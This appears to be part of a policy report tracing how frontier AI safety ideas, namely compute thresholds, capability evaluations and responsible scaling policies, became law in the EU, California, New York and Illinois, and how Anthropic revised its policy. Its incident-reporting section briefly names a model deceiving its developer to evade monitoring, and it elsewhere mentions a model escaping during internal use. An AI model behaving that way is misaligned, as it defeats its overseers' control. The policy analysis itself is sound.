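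The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) shows the safety community's standing in May 2024. It quotes Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Beth Barnes, founder of METR, and Yoshua Bengio, among others. Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would obviously have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, hoped the commitments would lay the foundation for domestic laws.

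On the second day, 27 nations made a related promise to develop shared risk thresholds, including for models that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

### Two thresholds and a veto

The European Union wrote a compute threshold into law in 2024. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as systemic risks or change the figure. The threshold is therefore a starting point for deciding which models these rules cover, which is close to what its academic supporters wanted.

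Llama 3.1 405B shows how much the choice of number matters. Its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the estimate in the previous section. That is nearly four times the European figure and 38 per cent of the American one. The same model was presumptively dangerous in Brussels and too small to report in Washington. (Because Meta released it before the Act's duties began in August 2025, the company has until August 2027 to comply.)

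In California, state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill, SB 1047, that went further than either. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. *Frontier AI Regulation* had used the same two figures. A political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, co-sponsored the bill. Developers of these models would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

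The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September after strong opposition from industry. In his veto message he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a familiar objection to using compute as a proxy for danger. It is a better reason to add rules for small models, as Biden's order had done for biology, than to leave the large ones without any. Newsom also commissioned a report on frontier AI from outside experts, and the state passed a lighter law a year later.

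### How the ideas travelled

Some of the founding authors went into government. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute in April 2024. Jade Leung, one of the seven researchers who co-wrote both main papers of 2023, became chief technology officer of the British institute. Bengio and Markus Anderljung helped lead the working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act.

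Others had influence through money and advice. At the end of 2023, Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had played a crucial role in drafting Biden's order. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy also funded staff in all three Senate offices that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had chosen to investigate AI.

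Politicians welcomed the advice because it was scarce. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that politicians in 2023 knew how little they understood about AI and were glad to have leading experts explain it. The experts also shared their warnings and the policies they favoured. Leicht's main example is Sunak, who met prominent safety advocates repeatedly before he founded the institute and called the summit.

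Critics told Politico that the network was skewing policy. One biosecurity researcher called it "an epic infiltration". Another said lawmakers took catastrophic risk for granted because the people around them kept mentioning it, and that Washington had skipped the research into whether the risk exists. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, noted that the money was "overwhelmingly lopsided", since people in technology who disagreed had no comparable funding. He also thought many of the advocates considered a few closely watched companies safer than many competing ones.

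Some of the complaints were about evidence. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, criticised a study on chatbots and biological weapons by researchers funded by Open Philanthropy, saying anyone could find the same information with Google. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, said her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to emphasise catastrophic risks to win future grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats began before its first Open Philanthropy grant.

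Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered that having little data on catastrophes that have not happened does not make concern about them unfounded. People had called his organisation's work on pandemics speculative until COVID arrived. He acknowledged real disagreement among experts but said a broad set of them now recognised the risks from AI. Samuel Hammond, an economist sympathetic to the movement, said its members believed what they were saying and that Washington could deal with present and future harms at the same time.

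Biden's order is some evidence against the charge that catastrophic risk crowded out everything else. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, describes the order as driven by concern about broader harms to society, including algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs. The part on frontier models is a few pages of a much longer document. Safety advocates hadn't simply captured Congress either. Representative Ted Lieu remained noncommittal after an advocate from the Future of Life Institute pressed him to restrict open-source AI. But Lieu also wondered why the groups that lobbied him about extinction so rarely asked for laws against facial recognition, which supports the critics' charge.

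### The loss

The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's order (PYMNTS, *Trump Repeals Biden’s Executive Order on AI Development and Use*). President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He cancelled many of Biden's other orders and actions at the same time, according to the law firm briefing *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). Three days later he signed his own order, which called for AI "free from ideological bias" (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025, *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*).

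The revocation immediately ended the duty to report. Commerce had stopped taking comments on its quarterly reporting rule in October 2024, and AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal that November. Commerce had not issued a final version when Biden left office. The revocation also removed the department's instruction to issue one, and the quarterly reports never began.

The legal power behind the reports survived. Commerce had relied on Executive Order 13603 (2012), which delegates the president's powers under the Defense Production Act to the departments. Trump amended that order in March 2026 but did not revoke it (*Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act*, Federal Register, 2026). A later administration could probably send out the survey again without a new law from Congress.

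The third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Three days later, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, treats all three new names as signs that governments had stopped talking about safety.

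The institutes' work changed less than their names. The British government said its institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Those priorities are, if anything, closer to the list in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* than the institute's earlier ones. CAISI kept the testing agreements that its predecessor had signed with Anthropic and OpenAI. In July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for the government to be at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models. This was the reverse of emptying, because the word "safety" disappeared but the testing continued. The renaming took away no power to stop a release, because the institutes had never had any.

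### Who lost access, and who kept it

The largest loss was in the White House. Ben Buchanan and other advisers left with Biden, and outside experts who had helped draft the order no longer had officials who wanted their drafts. In the Senate, Republicans took the majority in January 2025, so Schumer could no longer set the agenda. Fellows in congressional offices were at less risk of losing their positions, because members of Congress hire their own staff and a new president cannot remove those staff.

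Leicht observes that Democrats said little about Vance's speech and did little to protect the institute or the order. He thinks AI safety's closeness to the Democrats drew Republican retaliation, but it wasn't close enough for the Democrats to defend it.

Advocates kept more of their access outside the White House. Anthropic still had its agreement with the American institute, and in 2025 it published a proposed transparency framework for legislators, which CSIS says was meant to inform the debates on state bills then under way. Leung remained at the British institute. Bengio, Anderljung and the other drafters of the EU code continued their work through the first half of 2025, and the Commission published the code that July. The community therefore lost access mainly in one government, but that government had authority over most of the leading developers.

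At least one person who had warned about AI gained access to the White House. Elon Musk had called for a moratorium on advanced AI in 2023 and was a close adviser to Trump by January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Nothing suggests that Musk argued for keeping the order, so his case mainly shows that having an adviser who worries about AI does not protect a rule.

### The change of government as a natural experiment

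The change of US president has some features of a natural experiment, which is an event outside researchers' control that changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one. The inauguration didn't change the merits of the four ideas, and the safety community didn't choose its date. The EU had adopted some of the same ideas and had no comparable upheaval. In Britain, the Conservatives had founded the institute, and Labour kept it after defeating them in July 2024.

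The table shows the situation in mid-2025. It includes the AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation that Biden's Commerce Department issued in his last days in office. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule restricted the export of weights for models trained with compute above a set threshold.

| Idea | Instrument | Legal footing | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
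| Compute threshold | Executive Order 14110 (10²⁶) | Presidential order | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Compute threshold | EU AI Act (10²⁵) | Statute | In force, with duties due to start in August 2025 |
| Compute threshold | California's SB 1047 (10²⁶ and $100 million) | Bill | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| Compute threshold | AI Diffusion Rule | Agency rule | Commerce told officials in May 2025 not to enforce it |
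| Compute reporting | Commerce's survey and proposed quarterly rule | Defense Production Act, on the order's instruction | Companies answered a survey; Commerce never issued the final rule |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | British institute | Government body without its own statute | Renamed in February 2025; still tests models |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | American institute | Office in the Commerce Department | Renamed in June 2025; still tests models |
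| Responsible scaling policy | Seoul commitments | Voluntary promise | Still in place, with 20 companies |

This is a seriously flawed experiment because the election that removed the advocates also brought in a president whose party had promised to revoke the order. He could have revoked it just as easily if all of Biden's advisers had stayed. The comparison with Europe is also flawed, because Vance used his Paris speech partly to warn European governments about regulating American companies, and Britain changed its institute's name that same week.

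Europe also provides little evidence about ideas whose authors have lost access, because the authors there still had access. The American institute is the best example, since an administration with no sympathy for the safety community continued the tests there for its own reasons.

### Whether the legal form made the difference

Several cases in the table do not fit the claim that executive orders lapse while agencies and statutes persist, although Biden's order and the EU's Act do.

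Executive orders don't lapse when a president leaves office, so an order survives if the new president finds it useful or doesn't care enough to cancel it. The 2012 order on defence production has outlasted three changes of president. In January 2025 Trump kept an order on energy for AI data centres that Biden had signed the week before. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggested that he may have kept it because he wanted the industry to grow.

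Agencies survived better than their rules did. Companies were supposed to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, but shortly before then the responsible under-secretary told officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The rule had gone through the formal steps that the reporting rule never completed, but this kept it alive only four months longer. If Commerce had finished the reporting rule in December 2024, the new administration might well have dropped that too.

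The evidence on statutes is limited. The European Commission later listed the duties for general-purpose models among the few parts of the AI Act that already applied, so the threshold did take effect on schedule. But no government hostile to the Act had come to power in Brussels, so we don't know how it would have fared under one. Legislatures also tend to pass statutes where support is already broad, and broad support would help a rule survive in any legal form. SB 1047 shows the risk of seeking a statute. Its supporters wanted one with a real duty to hold back dangerous models, and they got nothing that year.

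The cases better fit a narrower claim, that a rule is safer when more people have to agree to remove it. A president can revoke an order with a signature, and an under-secretary can suspend enforcement with an instruction. Amending the EU Act takes a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the Parliament and the member states. The institutes are an exception, because they lasted even though either government could have closed its institute without asking the legislature. They probably lasted because ministers who cared about national security wanted to know what the models could do.

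Eight rows are too few to settle the question, and they are not independent, because one election decided what happened to most of the American instruments. If a few states had voted differently, Biden's order might have stayed in force, and executive orders might have looked quite durable.

### What Leicht and Whittlestone proposed

Leicht thinks the approach of 2023 cannot work again. Politicians now believe they understand AI, so they no longer need an expert to introduce it, and the experts have political reputations. A quick search shows which side an adviser took on SB 1047. The advocates also lack the usual means of influencing politicians. Voters tell pollsters they support AI safety rules, but they rank the subject far below other concerns. Neither party has adopted it, and the policies are too costly to pass Congress without a public fight.

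He warns against selling the same agenda under a new name, because officials will notice that the new expert on "AI security" wants exactly what the old expert on AI safety wanted. He thinks a new name helps only if advocates first decide which of their 2023 recommendations they are willing to give up. The British institute's renaming offers some support for this, since it came with a narrower set of tasks.

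He also warns against victories that do too much political damage, such as new state laws, alliances with groups that oppose AI for unrelated reasons, and strict enforcement of the remaining rules in Europe and elsewhere. He thinks each would strengthen the impression that safety advocates are against technology, and he doubts that state laws could affect the most advanced AI anyway.

Some of the surviving rules need people to update and enforce them, and under this advice the people who understand them best would stand aside. Leicht gives this problem too little weight. His doubts about state laws also look less convincing now. Three states have since passed laws on frontier models, and CSIS reports that their main elements are inspiring a possible federal bill. But the Trump administration has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which is the kind of backlash he predicted.

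Jess Whittlestone, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, also co-wrote both main papers of 2023. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, she recommends taking several approaches at once. She wants advocates to keep trying to persuade officials and the public, and also to look for policies that reduce the risks from AI while serving a government's other aims, such as preparing for cyberattacks on essential services or using AI to develop vaccines. She insists that the second benefit be genuine and opposes misdescribing safety policies to get them adopted. The testing institutes are one of her examples, because a government that wants growth or military strength also has reasons to know what AI can do.

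She also expects political interest to return, perhaps after an accident or a startling new ability, and wants advocates to have detailed proposals ready. Leicht is less confident about this, arguing that AI might go well until it goes very badly, and that the first serious accident could be a catastrophe. The two positions are compatible, since advocates lose little by writing a proposal that is never used. Federal interest did revive in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of a model that was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. Much of the preparation for compute reporting was done in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which works out the definitions, schedule and legal basis but still uses the threshold from 2023.

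## 2025 and 2026: the ideas become law in Europe and three American states

In July 2025, six months after President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, the European Commission published its code of practice for the AI Act. Over the next twelve months, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a law on frontier models. All four texts call for a safety framework, so the largest developers now have to produce a document that companies began writing voluntarily in 2023. They differ on how much that document must commit a company to.

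Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

New York enacted two versions of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature passed a strict version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a replacement with lawmakers. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the June text on 19 December and the amendment replacing it on 27 March 2026. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after she signed it, on 19 March, so it seems to have formally been law for eight days.

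The table compares the five texts. The European column combines the AI Act with the safety chapter of the voluntary code. Meta refused to sign the code, and a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the Act's duties.

| | EU Act and code | California SB 53 | New York, June 2025 | New York, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million of computing, plus some smaller copies | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
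| Developers with the main duties | All providers of such models | Revenue above $500 million | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | Optional | None | Optional | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
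| Bar on releasing an unsafe model | Yes, in the code | Only if the company's own framework has one | Yes | Only if the company's own framework has one | Only if the company's own framework has one |
| Enforcer | Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | Attorney general and the emergency agency |
| Highest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
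| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | March 2026, for eight days | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 |

### Who has to comply

The three state laws now define a frontier model in almost the same words, as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anderljung and colleagues had offered that figure as an example in 2023. South Korea uses the same number in the decree that implements its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026.

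The states closed one loophole that Anderljung and colleagues had pointed out, in which a second company trains a published model past the threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which counts the operations used in the original training and in any later fine-tuning. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and a second adds 2 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the second company's model seems to fall under the law.

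Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A smaller developer above the compute threshold must still publish a short report on each new model, tell the state about serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But all three laws authorize civil penalties only against large developers, so a smaller one that ignores these duties faces no fine under these laws.

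New York's June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), based a developer's duties on its spending rather than its revenue. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell yet would have had the full set of duties under that text, but has very few under the amended one. The June text also covered some models made by distillation, or training a smaller model on a larger one's output. CSIS suggests that legislators had the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap R1 model in mind, and later realized that developers might find other ways to make small models powerful.

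The European threshold covers many more models. In May 2026, CSIS used estimates by the research group Epoch AI to count three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. None of the three is Anthropic's, but the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic as one of the companies the Illinois law covers. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to guess who is above the threshold. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have registered with them.

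None of the state thresholds changes automatically. Each year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, and the legislature then decides. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. In 2023, researchers gave much the same reasons for basing thresholds on compute. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have had the attorney general propose ways to handle smaller developers that turned out to be dangerous, but covering them would still have required a new law. In Europe, the Commission can bring a smaller developer's dangerous model under the rules by designating it directly.

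### What a developer must write, test and report

A large developer in California must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify models with catastrophic capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the protection of model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. New York and Illinois copied the list. New York's amended text, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires the developer to describe its approach "in detail".

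These are the parts of a responsible scaling policy, but the law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguard a model needs when it reaches one. A company could probably satisfy the requirement by writing that it will consider its options. However, the law separately requires companies to comply with their frameworks. If a company promises to pause when a safeguard is missing and then carries on, the attorney general can sue, whereas in 2023 the company would have risked only criticism.

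This is a gain for the idea, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, because a firm promise now carries much more legal risk than a vague one. The company may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute sets no minimum standard for the new version.

No state law names a test that a developer must run. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under its own framework, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. New York's June text would also have required the developer to describe its testing procedure in detail and keep records good enough for someone else to repeat the tests, but the amendment removed that requirement. Those records would have shown how thoroughly a company had tested its model before reporting that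 it found no problems.

Unlike the June text, the amended text requires large developers to send the state a summary, usually every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This matters because a developer may use a powerful model for months before selling it, and the model could escape or be stolen during that time. The amendment also added loss of control to the definition of catastrophic risk and lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries in that definition from 100 to just over 50.

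The European and American rules differ in what officials and the public can see. Under the European code, a developer sends the Commission its framework and a report on each model, and publishes summaries only where they help to assess or reduce the risks. The American laws make more information public but let companies redact trade secrets and security details. California's law gives officials no general right to see the full framework, and only requires the company to keep the redacted parts for five years. New York's June text had let the attorney general see everything except what federal law required the company to withhold.

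The definition of a reportable incident is narrower than it first appears. If thieves steal the weights of a frontier model, California's law counts this as a critical safety incident only when the theft results in death or injury. Under New York's June text, a developer would have had 72 hours to report a theft that gave demonstrable evidence of increased danger, whether or not it had hurt anyone. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring does count in all three states without an injury, provided that it happens outside a test and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. (CSIS puts the Illinois deadline at 15 days, but the enacted text gives 72 hours.)

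Compute reporting has largely disappeared from the American laws. A company can plan and finish a training run of any size without telling a state government, and it doesn't have to publish anything about a model until release. The registration forms in New York and Illinois cover owners, addresses and contacts, but not chips or training runs. New York's new office could change this, because it may write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The closest remaining equivalent to Biden's reporting duty is in EU law, which requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP.

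### Whether anything must ever stop

CSIS compared later bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York and found that none included SB 1047's shutdown duty. European legislators, including those who wanted the strictest rules, had never considered such a duty. Experts told CSIS that even staunch supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

The rule against releasing dangerous models lasted a little longer. New York's June text barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. The amendment replaced the whole article and omitted both provisions.

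New York's amended law still forbids a large developer from deploying a frontier model, but only if the company has not filed its disclosure statement or paid its share of the office's costs. Illinois has the same rule. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. A developer that registers on time and follows its own framework can release a model that its tests have shown to be dangerous, unless the framework forbids it.

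The European code is stronger here. A company that signs it agrees to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, it agrees to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until they are. The company makes this judgement itself, using criteria from its own framework, so the code shares the main weakness of the 2023 scaling policies. But the AI Act lets the Commission demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and fine one that refuses. None of the three American laws gives an official that power.

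The states adopted the number from the founding texts' compute threshold but dropped the most important duty attached to it, which was to hold back a model when severe risks remain. They require companies to publish test results but don't require anyone to act on a bad one. The responsible scaling policy fared better, because a court can now enforce a company's promise to pause, but making that promise is voluntary. Europe kept the operative part of all four ideas in some form.

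### Outside auditors

Legislators found it hardest to agree on whether outsiders should check developers. In June 2025, the report that Newsom had commissioned after his veto favoured evaluation by independent experts. In July, SB 53's drafters added a requirement that developers hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final text, so a developer now only has to disclose whether it used one.

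New York followed a similar course. CSIS reports that the RAISE Act at first required outside evaluation and met fierce opposition. That requirement was gone by the time the bill passed in June 2025. The first print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* also had a section on the rights of employees who report dangers, but neither the June text nor the amended one has it. California and Illinois protect such employees.

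Illinois made the audit law through SB 315. Its chief House sponsor, Democratic representative Daniel Didech, had already proposed audits of large developers in another bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see material redacted from the developer's public documents, though the developer may require auditors to read it on its premises without taking notes. The developer then publishes the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days.

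News reports and law firms called these "safety audits" of AI models. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section on frameworks and transparency, and assesses the developer's internal controls. An auditor could find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, or broke its own rules by releasing a model. But a company whose framework sets a very high threshold for danger can follow that framework and pass the audit with a model that an outside evaluator would have stopped. Shevlane and colleagues had wanted auditors to examine the model itself.

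The officials who might act on the report also receive the redacted version. Perhaps they could obtain the rest in a lawsuit, but they would first need a reason to sue, which might be in the redacted part.

The European code requires independent evaluation of the model itself unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. Companies complained that this went beyond the AI Act, while Yoshua Bengio insisted that they should not "grade their own homework". The second exception could apply widely, because few organisations can test a frontier model and a company has little reason to search hard for an evaluator.

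Illinois law and a pending Michigan bill put legal duties on evaluators, which CSIS worries may discourage the small research groups that do much of this work. The Illinois law as enacted reduces that concern because its penalty clause applies only to developers. Virginia and Connecticut have enacted a different model, based on independent verification organisations, which a draft bill in Congress also includes.

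### The price of a violation

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. A developer with revenue of $40 billion a year earns about $76,000 a minute, so that fine equals about 13 minutes of revenue. A repeat violation in New York or Illinois can cost $3 million, or about 39 minutes of revenue. The June text of New York's law would have allowed $30 million, or about six and a half hours.

The maximum European fine for the same company is 3 per cent of its annual turnover, which is $1.2 billion, or 11 days of turnover. California would have to prove 1,200 separate violations to fine it that much.

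Whether a fine changes a decision depends on what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose that keeping a model back for a month, as its framework requires, would cost this developer $400 million. If its managers cared only about money, they would release the model whenever

*p* × *F* < $400 million,

where *p* is the chance of being caught and fined and *F* is the fine. With *F* at $1 million the inequality holds even if *p* is 1, so they would release the model knowing they would pay. With *F* at $1.2 billion they would hold it back once the chance of a full fine passed one in three.

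Managers also have to consider that a state lawsuit would embarrass the company, worry its customers and give investors grounds to sue. No court has yet decided how to count violations, so the total fine is hard to predict. A fixed cap also weighs more on smaller companies. For a developer that only just qualifies, with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 17 hours of revenue instead of 13 minutes. But the companies with the most powerful models mostly have the most revenue, and the state fines alone are too small to matter much to them. The injunction that New York dropped would have been harder to ignore, because a company can't just pay a fine and carry on as before when a court has ordered it to stop.

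A sponsor of the RAISE Act had promised on the New York State Senate's website that the act would leave no one with an incentive to put profits before safety. That was already optimistic when the fines were $10 million and $30 million. The amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

### Why the lighter bills passed

CSIS compared nine texts: six state bills, the European code, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposed transparency framework. All nine call for a published safety framework and for assessing and reducing risks, but they differ in which models and harms they cover. On the states, CSIS mainly concluded that the most demanding bills "failed to gain traction", while modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law.

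In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but complained that not all of them reported consistently. Such a law requires little change from companies that already do these things. It does more to bring in companies that had published nothing and to keep the others from quietly stopping.

The first half needs some qualification, because both of the demanding bills, California's SB 1047 and the June version of New York's RAISE Act, passed their legislatures. California's governor then vetoed SB 1047, and New York's governor negotiated a weaker version of the RAISE Act. Legislators in two large states were willing to vote to require companies to hold back dangerous models. This suggests that the obstacle was narrower than a general lack of support, since companies that oppose a bill need to persuade only one governor.

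Illinois is another difficulty for the theory. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Senate passed the bill with its mandatory audit by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, with Republicans among the sponsors. California and New York had found a mandatory audit too controversial. By then two states had tried the rest of the text, so the audit was the main new burden. Advocates may do better by adding one duty to a law that companies have accepted than by asking for every duty at once.

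CSIS describes a "lock-in effect" in which New York and a bill in Massachusetts moved quickly towards California's text once it was settled. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) also found that much of New York's final text came from California's. Even the preamble was copied. California's legislators wrote that they intended to create more transparency, "but" that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care. New York's legislators repeated this with "and" in place of "but". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers the three laws together a de facto national standard, because developers are unlikely to build separate models for each state.

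Safety researchers hoped for this path dependence in 2023, but the starting text was a compromise from September 2025 that no longer included the duties to stop and to hire evaluators. New York would probably have kept more of its own law if California had legislated second.

The safety community was involved while this happened. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an official analysis of SB 53, lists three outside groups as the bill's sources: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The last two work on AI safety. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, was a vice-chair in the European drafting process and also helped write the report that Newsom commissioned. CSIS found that many of the same companies, experts and campaign groups were active in all of these places, and that some of the groups shared philanthropic funders.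 The state laws are therefore poor evidence that the ideas can spread without their advocates, and better evidence that an idea can lose its operative part while its advocates are still involved.

### A first step or a bad bargain

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that supporters saw it as a critical first step towards transparency. There is a reasonable case for starting with transparency, because nobody in 2025 could specify the test that detects each dangerous capability and the safeguard that makes it acceptable. A general ban on "unreasonable" risk leaves a judge to decide what is acceptable, possibly after the harm. Published frameworks let outsiders compare companies' methods, as METR had hoped, and a legislature can later require the best of them.

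Others argue that legislators gave up safety in these same laws. Much of their evidence comes from CSIS, although it approves of the state laws on the whole. CSIS cites ratings by SaferAI, a group that assesses companies' risk management, in which the best company scored 34 per cent. Publishing a weak framework makes its weakness visible, but someone still needs the power to act on it. CSIS also points to Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep its Mythos model from general release. Anthropic acted as the Seoul commitments required, but no authority could have compelled it to, and another company might have released a similar model.

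The disagreement depends partly on what the alternative was. In California, Newsom had already vetoed the stronger bill, so supporters of SB 53 could fairly say the choice was between a transparency law and no law. In New York, the legislature had passed the stronger text, and it needed only Hochul's signature. If lawmakers had refused to negotiate, she might have vetoed it, leaving the state with no incident reports, office or enforceable frameworks. But the critics' complaint is stronger in New York, because legislators gave up a duty they had already voted for.

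A first step is also supposed to lead to a second, and Illinois took one by requiring independent audits. A developer there can follow federal rules instead of the state's only if the federal rules also require independent audits, whereas California and New York require only that they include equivalent incident reporting. New York's office must send its first recommendations for improving the law by January 2028, and the Illinois agency must do so a year later. The recommendations will change the law only if the legislatures act on them.

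## 2024 to 2026: companies rewrite the frameworks that the laws rely on

A company can change much of what SB 53 requires of it by editing its own safety framework, even though changing the law itself takes a vote of the legislature. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of the European code.

The California and European rules both provide for revisions to company frameworks, and California requires companies to justify them. According to Zhu, the European code requires a company to reassess its framework at least once a year, explain in a changelog how and why it changed, and send each update to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. Neither set of rules requires a company to list every commitment it has changed.

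Anthropic has carried a change from its voluntary policy into its legal one. The company treats its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary and since December 2025 has addressed its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The scaling policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Sixteen days later Anthropic issued its third revision of the compliance framework in about seven months, changing a threshold for automated research to match the policy. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the framework's three earlier versions from the site that hosted them, so outsiders can read the company's list of changes but can't check it against the old texts.

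### The pause promise before 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic softened its 2023 promise to pause when its safety procedures fell behind. Under version 2.0 of its policy, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that it could not put in place immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

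Anthropic kept part of its commitment to pause until February 2026. It promised to pause training if a new model matched one that required ASL-3 security and that security was not yet in place.

Meanwhile Anthropic widened its exception for reckless rivals. Williams and Freund trace the exception's history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI. The 2023 version covered an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate, which is close to the admission METR had wanted.

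### What version 3.0 requires

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped the remaining promise to pause and divided the policy's safeguards into two columns. The first lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors. The second lists what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

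For some models, the columns are nearly the same. If a model could help people with basic technical training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet its own recommendation.

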